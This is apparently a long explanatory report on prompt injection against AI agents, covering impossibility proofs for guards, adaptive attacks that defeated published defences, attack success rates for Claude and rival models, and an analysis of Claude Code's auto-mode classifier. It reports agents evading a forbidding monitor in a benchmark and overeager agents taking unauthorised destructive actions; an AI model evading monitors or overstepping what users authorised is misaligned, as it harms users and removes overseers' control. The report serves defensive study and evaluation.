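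The theorem does not settle which rule to choose, because that depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If refusing a genuine request does 1 unit of harm and paying a forgery does c units, then paying everything does 5c units and refusing everything does 95. Paying everything is better as long as a forgery does less than 19 times as much harm as a refusal. That may well be true of small refunds, but it is much less likely to be true of requests to run a program on a machine that stores passwords. Attackers who discover that the agent pays everyone will also send more forgeries.

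An agent can avoid this dilemma when it has a reliable way to check requests. Suppose that 90 of the 95 genuine requests carry a digital signature that attackers cannot forge. An agent that pays only signed requests pays no forgeries and refuses only 5 genuine requests. The dilemma remains only for the ten unsigned requests. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that the theorem no longer applies once a trusted check separates the two cases, and they do not claim that every deployment contains cases that look identical. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, which is plausible but not proved by the theorem, because each kind of check covers only some of the stories an attacker could invent.

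Evidence weaker than a signature can also help, though how much varies by model. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave agents a limited task and then a request that went beyond it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9 per cent of these requests without any history, and 7.0 per cent when it had seen earlier, legitimate requests from the same person. For GPT-5.4, the share fell only from 36.2 to 24.5 per cent.

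This theorem is not specific to language models. A human clerk with the same emails would face the same choice, and so would a model that separated instructions from data perfectly. The theorem therefore supports OpenAI's comparison with scams more than it supports the NCSC's diagnosis. It can also apply when an agent runs an attacker's program without obeying any planted instruction, as happened in Rehberger's attack on Claude Code, provided the agent could not tell that program from a harmless one.

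### Judging what a program will do

A coding agent usually has more evidence than a claim in an email, because it can inspect the program it is about to run. AI Now assumed that harmful programs share no feature that a safeguard could check for without also blocking legitimate work. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a precise version of this assumption in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*.

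Amer and colleagues define a guard as any program that reads a model's output and either blocks it or lets it pass. A policy is a set of forbidden outputs, and a perfect guard blocks all of them and passes everything else. Assuming that the model could produce any finite string of characters, they prove that a perfect guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly answers whether a given output is forbidden.

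An algorithm can always check whether an output contains a phrase from a banned list, but no algorithm can always tell whether a program would do something harmful when run. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. If a step that deletes the user's files is added to the end of a harmless program, the new program is harmful if and only if the original one finishes. A perfect guard against harmful programs could therefore be used to solve Turing's problem for every program, which is impossible. The same limit applies to a guard that is itself a language model. Every guard enforcing such a ban misjudges infinitely many outputs, and any guard that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many harmless outputs.

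Amer and colleagues explain that this result is less serious than it sounds, because infinitely many errors can still be rare. In any pattern of use, a finite list of outputs accounts for nearly everything the model produces. A guard that passed only the harmless outputs on that list would let nothing forbidden through and would seldom block anything harmless, although there is no general method for drawing up the list. Real models also have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if only as an impossibly long table. The problem also becomes decidable if every program has to finish within a known number of steps, because the guard can run the program and check what it does.

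Amer and colleagues discuss the NCSC's post without claiming to have proved it right. One of their results covers messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but it assumes the recipient can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. That assumption does not hold for an agent that a document can mislead.

### What the proofs leave open

None of these theorems gives a failure rate for a real product. Amer and colleagues show why a low average error rate can be misleading when some uses are attacks. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, they get past the guard with probability σ, and each success costs at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however well the guard handles ordinary requests. For example, if one use in 10,000 is an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and each success costs £100,000, the expected loss is at least £5 per use. Finding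 σ for a particular agent requires testing it.

The proofs also don't rule out a different kind of model that avoids the weakness. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) tried to prove the NCSC's diagnosis directly in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, but the diagnosis might not hold where their assumptions fail. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. In the models they consider, a token gets the same embedding whether it comes from the developer or a stranger. Later layers add context, which may make it possible to identify the source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in identifying the source is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when trusted and untrusted text produce the same internal representations equally often, and 1 when their representations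 never overlap. At a TV of 0.9, even the best method would be wrong 5 per cent of the time.

Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains in the later layers, and add that developers can train a model on only finitely many of the endless ways to word the same content. They conclude that no defence inside such a model can guarantee that rewording alone will never change which actions it permits. This is reasonable as a claim about guarantees, but they end the proof by concluding that the defence must fail for some wording, which does not follow. A calculator that has passed a thousand tests might also get every other sum right, even though the tests don't prove that it will.

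Their theorem does not cover a model that processes trusted and untrusted text in separate components, or one that prevents untrusted text from influencing the parts that decide about tools. Pant and colleagues point to an existing method, ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different embeddings from the first layer onwards. An attacker cannot fake that difference by typing something, but the model still has to act on it. The *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* describes the challenge as making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

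Conventional computing gives some reason for hope, but it also suggests that a solution may take a long time. In 2003 the chip maker AMD introduced a hardware feature that lets a computer mark parts of its memory as data that it must never run as a program. Attackers responded by reusing pieces of legitimate programs already in memory. Pant and colleagues estimate that containing this family of attacks took about three decades and several layers of defence. Even a new kind of language model that separated instructions from data would not stop the forged refund approval, because the forgery contains no instruction.

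Safeguards that restrict actions avoid the hardest part of the problem, because they do not have to judge text. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be perfect when the policy is a list of forbidden actions and the monitor sees every action and can stop it. The monitor does not have to predict what a program will do, because it can wait until the program is about to take a forbidden action. It can let a program that might delete the user's files run, and stop it only if it is about to delete them.

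Proofs that a particular agent design is secure rely on rules of this kind, but the protection a rule gives depends on which actions it lists. A monitor can perfectly enforce the rule "No program may contact an outside address." It cannot do the same for "No program may write anything harmful to a file", because writing to a file is an ordinary action and the monitor would have to determine whether the content is harmful, which raises the same undecidable question that the guard faces. The guarantee also fails if the program can act in a way that the monitor cannot see or stop.

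## What attack tests show about models and detectors

The proofs do not establish how often real models and detectors fail, and the only way to find out is to attack them. Testers report the result as an attack success rate. This can mean the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, or the share of test scenarios in which at least one of a set number of attempts does, and the two can differ widely. In 2025 many published defences had rates close to zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve of them again and achieved rates above 90 per cent against most. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so it is unlikely to have been hostile to the industry.

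### Attackers who adapt

The original tests mostly used fixed sets of existing attacks, often written for other models. A defence can do well on these because its developers have already seen those attacks or similar ones. A real attacker who fails can change the attack and try again. Nasr and colleagues therefore used automated and human attackers who adapted to each defence. They allowed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all, rather than how little computing power it would take.

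Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection. The other two target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden answers from the model.

Some of the defences only change the prompt. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content so that the model does not lose track of it. Spotlighting marks part of the text with special symbols to show the model what to trust. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated everyday tasks for agents, had success rates as low as 1 per cent against these two defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Training a model on known attacks was no better. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained in this way, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with fixed attacks to 96 per cent with adaptive ones.

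Nasr and colleagues also tested four detectors, a type of classifier. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard. Many successful injections looked like ordinary office business, so a detector could have blocked them only by also blocking a lot of legitimate text. These detectors already blocked more legitimate text than other defences did. Combining several detectors did not stop the attacks. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they are easy to add and they block unsophisticated attackers.

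One test of a defence called MELON gives an idea of how much secrecy helps. MELON relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker knew nothing of the check, and 95 per cent when the attacker knew exactly how it worked.

These rates mostly describe an attacker who can keep revising an attack until it works, so they don't measure the chance that a single planted web page will succeed. The automated attacker also received each detector's confidence score as feedback, which an outsider would not normally get. But people did better with less information. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and compared them with the automated attacker on a subset of the scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 69 per cent of those scenarios, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

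The study's larger limitation is its age. The twelve defences were add-ons or research models, and the commercial models alongside them were from the Gemini 2.5 Pro generation. The study is good evidence that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test can be worthless, but it does not measure the models that companies sell now.

### Claude models in 2026

Anthropic publishes unusually detailed attack success rates in its system cards, the reports on abilities and safety tests that come with each new model. VentureBeat reported the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, even without extra safeguards. But when the model operated a computer through the graphical interface, by clicking and typing, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6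 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

Anthropic's July system card for Opus 5 compares four later models in three settings. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attack tool from the security company Gray Swan, and the browser tests use attacks by professional testers. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. All the figures are for models that reason at length before acting and have no extra safeguards.

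| Model | Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Computer use: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 7.14% (7) | 31.5% (81) |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8) | 0.82% (4) | 29.7% (71) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7) | 2.25% (4) | 0.93% (9) |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.54% (1) | 3.70% (11) |

Opus 4.8 came out at the end of May, so within about two months Anthropic had cut the rate for its Opus models by a factor of 12 in coding, 13 in computer use and 8 in the browser.

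Progress has been uneven, though. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt-injection benchmark, and its hijack rate in coding is also very low. In the browser, however, it was nearly as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8, whereas an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had a rate of only 5.9 per cent there, according to VentureBeat. The effect of reasoning before acting also depends on the setting. For Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the coding rate from 17.44 per cent to 7.03 but was associated with a higher rate in the browser, 31.5 per cent against 17.8. A low rate in one setting may not carry over to another, so a buyer who wants a coding agent should ask for the coding figure.

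The same card also reports results with "probes", detectors in Anthropic's products that inspect the material an agent fetches and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. With probes on, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in coding fell from 7.03 per cent to 2.09, so the probes stopped about 70 per cent of the attacks that would have worked. In computer use, the rate fell only from 7.14 per cent to 5.11, a reduction of less than 30 per cent. For Opus 5 in coding, probes cut the rate from 0.56 per cent to 0.18 and the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4. Probes seem well worth having, but some attacks get past both the model and the probes.

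### The Gray Swan benchmark

Most comparisons between companies use a benchmark of indirect prompt injections that Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. The injections come from a public competition in which people attacked leading models across 28 scenarios, including coding, computer use and other tool use. The attackers tried to steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or move money. The benchmark's builders removed duplicate entries and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. A model's score is the probability that an attacker drawing from these attacks succeeds within a given number of attempts.

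The attack success rate on a single attempt was 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 0.2 per cent for Opus 5. Within 15 attempts, it rose to 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. The rate within 15 attempts was 2.6 per cent for Mythos 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives 2.8 per cent for Fable 5, the same model as Mythos 5 with tighter limits on dangerous uses.

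Other companies' models did much worse. Against the best of them, Muse Spark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 16.5 per cent of the time. The rate was 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, hardly better than the 20.8 per cent for GPT-5.5, and 30.4 and 43.9 per cent for two less capable versions of GPT-5.6. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, a higher rate than 15 attempts achieved against Opus 5. The comparison does not obviously favour Claude, because Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others may have had some, but it is still Anthropic's report on its competitors.

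Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has no comparable figure. It was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so people had developed some of them directly against it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks in an older Gray Swan test had success rates of up to 92 per cent against models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's figures are hard to compare with these. As VentureBeat points out, the system card for GPT-5.5 covers prompt injection in a single section, which reports resistance to known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services. Given the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, resistance to known attacks is not very reassuring.

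### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A single attack on Opus 4.6 operating a computer succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. If attempts were independent, that chance would already be 98 per cent after twenty attempts (1 − 0.822²⁰) and almost 100 per cent after 200.

The same thing happens with other models. The third column of the table shows the result of the same calculation for each single-attempt rate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from Gray Swan's older test, and those in the bottom three rows come from its newer benchmark.

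| Model and number of attempts | One attempt | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, 10 attempts | 4.7% | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, 100 attempts | 4.7% | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, 200 attempts | 17.8% | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, 15 attempts | 0.5% | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, 15 attempts | 0.2% | 3% | 2.0% |

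The calculation goes wrong because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios and fail in others however often the attacker tries. The Opus 4.6 figures fit this very well, since 78.6 per cent would be 11 scenarios out of 14, and 57.1 per cent would be 8 out of 14. Anthropic's computer-use test in July had 14 scenarios, so the one in February probably did too. If so, three scenarios withstood all 200 attempts.

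If an attempt on any of the other 11 scenarios had a 22.7 per cent chance of success, the average over all 14 would be 11/14 × 22.7, which is the observed 17.8 per cent. After 20 attempts, attackers would have broken 78 per cent of the 14 scenarios, and the next 180 attempts would add almost nothing. The 11 scenarios surely differed among themselves as well, which would lower the share broken further. For a given average success rate, that share is highest when all scenarios are equally easy, as the simple calculation assumes.

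The risk to a defender depended heavily on the scenario. In the July browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded on 3.70 per cent of attempts, but all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, where about 43 per cent of attempts worked. In computer use, all 2,600 attempts on 13 of the scenarios failed, while about 15 of the 200 attempts on the remaining one succeeded. At that rate, 20 independent attempts on that scenario would have about a four-in-five chance of at least one success.

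The average rate therefore describes hardly any actual scenario. An attacker who needs to hijack one particular agent may fail, but one who can use any agent can look for those that are easier to hijack.

Clustering also matters when many agents read the same planted page. If 10,000 agents run the same model on much the same task, their failures will be concentrated on particular pages. Most planted pages may hijack none of them, and an occasional one may hijack thousands. An average rate of 0.2 per cent, or about 20 agents per page, does not show this variation, which an insurer would want to know about.

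### When more training attacks did not help

Developers use attack tools to improve models as well as to test them. They collect the attacks that work and train the model to resist them. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a larger collection of attacks often did not produce a safer model.

He et al. ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods not used in training. Under the most successful method, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set failed on 47.5 per cent of the test tasks, and the other copy failed on 27.5 per cent.

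*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents retrained on the larger set were easier to hijack. That is accurate only as a comparison between the two trained copies, not with the model before training. Zorz explains that the team chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B, so both copies had probably improved.

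The evidence for the comparison is also weaker than "three of four settings" suggests. The scores of 47.5 and 27.5 per cent represent 19 tasks and 11 tasks. By a simple significance test, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in ten if there were no real difference. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with another training method and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The larger collection did worse in two of these three additional settings and better in one, but the gaps were only one or two tasks. The experiment does show that doubling the number of broken practice tasks brought no visible benefit.

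He and colleagues' explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it in new words. To check this, they used a language model to sort each collection of attacks into basic strategies and to rate, from 0 to 1, how well those strategies accounted for attacks from a separate source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising early on. A tool that He and colleagues built to reward the discovery of new strategies reached about 0.60. A vendor's claim to have trained or tested an agent on thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also shows how much those attacks differed from one another.

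The paper's own training method, PIPETTE, did much better. Off-the-shelf attacks succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on average. Attackers who could revise their text over about 250 attempts still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. These attackers used a small model to write the attacks, so a stronger model might succeed more often.

The study also shows that a low attack rate can mislead, because an agent that gives up whenever a document looks suspicious is very secure but not very useful. With no attack present, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40.21 per cent of ordinary tasks before any training and 15.46 per cent after one kind of training on RL-Hammer's attacks. PIPETTE avoided this drop, at least on Qwen3-4B, which completed slightly more ordinary tasks afterwards (64.95 per cent against 61.86). Comparisons of attack rates should therefore include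 task completion rates.

### Is prompt injection nearly solved?

In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Eleven months later, Schneier published a post titled *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Boris Cherny of Anthropic was more excited about this resistance than about any of the model's other scores, and called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's headline used the phrase "may have solved" about prompt injection in browser agents, but the underlying result of zero successful attacks depends on auto mode.

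Claude models have become more resistant to attack, which supports the optimists. Within 100 attempts, 63 per cent of Gray Swan's attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5. Later Claude models did so well on Gray Swan's older benchmark that it no longer distinguished between them, and Anthropic stopped using it. Opus 5 scores 2.0 per cent on the newer benchmark, which is meant to be more realistic. The same set of attacks still works quite often on other companies' latest models, so the improvement is not only a result of Anthropic testing against outdated attacks.

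But this set of attacks is fixed. People wrote them in early 2026 against the models of the time, months before Opus 5 came out. Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security", which is why it also uses Shade. In the coding test, however, Shade used attacks developed against older models, which are easier for Opus 5 to withstand than attacks developed against Opus 5 itself. Anthropic used to run a live bug bounty, in which people attacked its latest model directly, but it was still setting up the one for Opus 5 when it published the card. The live bounty is the most important test, given how the human competitors did against the twelve defences of 2025.

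Even the existing coding test looks less reassuring when results are counted by scenario. Only 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, but with 200 attempts per scenario, Shade succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios, almost a third. With probes on, it still succeeded at least once in 4 scenarios.

Anthropic replies that its tests are harsher than real life, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and may be noticed if they try repeatedly. This is a fair point about a system that a company has built for its own use, but it is much weaker for a coding agent that anyone can install. An attacker can buy the same agent, practise on it in private until something works, and only then publish the result, so the victim faces a single attempt. Milanov and Khlaaf developed their July attack on one model and it worked unchanged on three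 others, so an attacker need not even practise on the model the victim uses.

On this evidence, Opus 5 is very hard to attack with a generic injection. Most attackers may well rely on those, so the improvement should prevent a lot of harm. The tests don't support the same confidence about an attacker with time, money and a copy of the product. A layer that lets a persistent attacker through in a third of scenarios, or even a tenth, is far from impermeable, and one success can be enough to run a program when a coding agent has a shell tool.

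Opus 5 is no longer the newest Claude model. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports progress in Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the three. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 states that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) finds the weakness in text that users paste in themselves, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the differences from Opus 5.

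A likely reason is that pasted text arrives inside the user's message, which developers train models to trust more than a fetched web page. The attacker needs the user to paste the malicious text unwittingly, but programmers routinely paste error messages and other people's code. The card for Opus 5 defines prompt injection as malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and a test built on that definition would miss attacks through pasted text.

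## Human approval against automated approval: Claude Code's auto mode

When a planted instruction misleads a model, or the model makes a dangerous mistake on its own, the next safeguard is whoever approves the command. In Claude Code, users used to approve commands, but Anthropic concluded that their approvals protected much less than they appeared to. In March 2026 it introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of the decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called this "a middle path" between frequent approvals and none.

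Anthropic made auto mode the default on three plans in August and has since extended it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), release 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week on Pro, Max and Team. Many users of those apps are not programmers, and the safety figures Anthropic published in August come only from Claude Code.

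### Approval fatigue

People who see too many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls approval fatigue. Users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts in March and 97 per cent in August. These rates are weak evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic adds that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual requests, though people may reject a plan simply because they would do the job differently.

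Users' settings are better evidence. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that bypasses prompts or set Claude Code to run shell commands without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, so in those sessions auto mode would not have replaced careful human review.

Having no reviewer is dangerous. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, ran six coding harnesses, including Claude Code's, with the same open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on tasks with hostile material planted in them. Attacks succeeded 29.2 per cent of the time when the harness could ask for approval, and 95.6 per cent when it skipped confirmations. The agents also completed more of their legitimate work without confirmations, which helps to explain why people turn them off. The lower figure probably overstates the protection that human approval gives,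 since the 2,500 trials presumably had no tired programmer clicking "yes" out of habit.

Software teams had this problem before AI agents. Many require a colleague's approval before they release a change, and *Patterns for Designing CI/CD Workflows* (2026) warns that pressure to ship can turn these approvals into rubber-stamping. Agents add automation bias, because most of their commands are fine and each uneventful approval gives the user a little more reason to trust the next command.

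Anthropic also has a commercial reason to drop the prompts. Vorwerck (2026) explains in *Running auto mode in production* that human review becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode checks both what the agent reads and what it does. Anthropic's probes scan what the agent reads and add a warning if something looks suspicious, but they still let the material through.

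A classifier then approves or blocks the actions the agent proposes. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the tools returned. Anthropic left out the explanations so that an agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and left out the tool output because it can contain injections. If an injection in a file leads the agent to try to send the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still block the upload without seeing the file, because the user did not ask for the upload.

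Claude Code can read files, and edit those inside the project, without approval. Most other actions go through a quick yes-or-no check, in which the classifier is instructed to block when in doubt. If this check flags an action, the classifier assesses it again with step-by-step reasoning. On 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the quick check alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the second check cut this to 0.4 per cent. However, the second check also raised the share of dangerous actions that were missed, from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a small set of real dangerous actions.

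When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode hands the decisions back to the user. Retrying keeps work moving, but an agent can also use it to get round the block. Crosley describes a September benchmark, EvasionBench, in which each task required something that a monitor forbade. Within three tries, and with no attacker encouraging them, agents attempted to evade the monitor on up to 98 per cent of the tasks and succeeded on up to 88 per cent.

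### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's main evidence for the change is a controlled study. A research vendor recruited 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

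The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent). Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

The drop from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with approval fatigue. But the rate was only 17 per cent even early in the session, when fatigue had had little time to build up, so something else must explain most of the misses. The testers may have trusted the agent too much, failed to understand the commands, or not cared about a project that wasn't theirs. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the difference matters because a programmer whose own files were at risk might well look harder. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.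 Either way, the result is discouraging for laws that rely on human oversight.

A catch rate also means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for this study. The 0.4 per cent false-alarm rate from March suggests that auto mode was not simply refusing many commands, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different work.

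The comparison is with a typical reviewer. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

### Commands that got past both reviewers

Anthropic published enough numbers to work out what would have happened if every command had needed approval from both the tester and auto mode.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
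| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode allowed 116 dangerous commands. The testers refused 6 of them, so 110, or 10.4 per cent of the total, would have passed both layers.

The testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5.2 per cent of the 116 it missed. If the two layers had failed independently, the testers would have refused those 116 at their overall rate of 13.6 per cent (143 of 1,053), which would have stopped about 16 and left 100. If the 1,053 cases were separate pieces of evidence, chance would produce a gap this large between the two refusal rates less than once in a hundred times. The likely reason for the gap is that some dangerous commands look more innocent than others to both people and classifiers.

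Even full independence between the layers would have lowered the figure only from 110 to 100. The testers missed 86 per cent, and a layer that misses so much adds little to any other.

Overlap between the layers' errors matters much more against an attacker, who would choose commands for their ability to get past both layers. Nobody chose the study's commands that way. If reviewers' errors were random, the attacker would need both reviewers to err on every attempt. But if both overlook the same kinds of command, the attacker has to find only one such command and can then reuse it. About one in ten commands in the study got past both layers, so an attacker trying similar commands might need only ten or so attempts to find one that works. Adding another layer that overlooks the same commands would hardly lengthen the search.

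People and classifiers both judge a command by its text, which may not reveal what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine command that clears out old build files and compiles a project again. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, so the same command can remove only the build files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another. Anthropic instructs its classifier to take account of any program the agent wrote earlier in the session, but that does not help with a program that was already in the project, because the classifier does not receive the files the agent reads. Willison had a similar worry in August about projects whose ordinary instructions lead the agent to install a harmful package, and was not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against that.

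Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also destroys one of the project's files. Harm occurred in 71.6 per cent of the tasks without any approval step and in 62.7 per cent with auto mode. The agent and the classifier both ran on models from companies other than Anthropic (GLM-5.3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna), so the experiment tests auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic sells.

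Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated environment and gives the reviewing model a short report of what the command did. If the model rejects the command, Caper undoes the changes. With Caper, only 7.8 per cent of the tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues made a harmless version of each task, with the same request and command but a safe tool. Caper blocked 1.0 per cent of these harmless tasks, whereas the same reviewing model without the report blocked 61.8 per cent. Without the report, the model often flagged a risk but could not distinguish the dangerous tools from the safe ones. Caper depends on the isolation holding, and Wu and colleagues did not test it against programs designed to behave well under observation.

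### Real sessions and other miss rates

Anthropic compared real sessions, which avoids the artificial setting of the study. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions.

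This favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. If each mode had 6 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6 and 2.4 per cent. Anthropic does not state how often its systems flagged sessions in each mode, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

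Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier for two weeks by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then tried a set of attacks that Anthropic had never received. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Over both sets together, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

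The gain on the unseen attacks is encouraging, because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. The new misses show that a fix can also create gaps. If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12 per cent, it fell to about 8 per cent (half of 12, plus 2 per cent of the other 88).

The 17 per cent miss rate that Anthropic reported in March is based on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' sessions, of which the classifier missed about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

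Nine misses in a sample of 52 are compatible with a true rate from about 9 to 30 per cent, so chance could account for the whole difference between 17 per cent in March and 11 per cent in August. The material also differed. An overeager agent's actions often look like reasonable ways to solve the user's problem, while the vendor's planted commands were clearly dangerous.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests in April and found a far higher miss rate. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job" on a shared computer where other people have jobs with similar names. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 unsafe actions that the agent attempted, or 81 per cent, partly because it does not send edits of project files to the classifier. When the agent could not find the proper command for deleting old data, it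 often edited the file that listed the data instead. But the classifier also missed 70.3 per cent of the unsafe actions it did review, and it blocked 31.9 per cent of the safe ones.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions by overeager agents | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unsafe actions on ambiguous tasks | 81% |
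| Apollo Research, after the fixes | Synthetic attacks in real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's 17 per cent, because they designed their tasks to fall at the limit of what the user had authorised. Anthropic also changed the classifier between March and August. Still, auto mode does well when a command is plainly dangerous and badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. A company deciding whether to use it should therefore consider which of these cases is closer to its own work.

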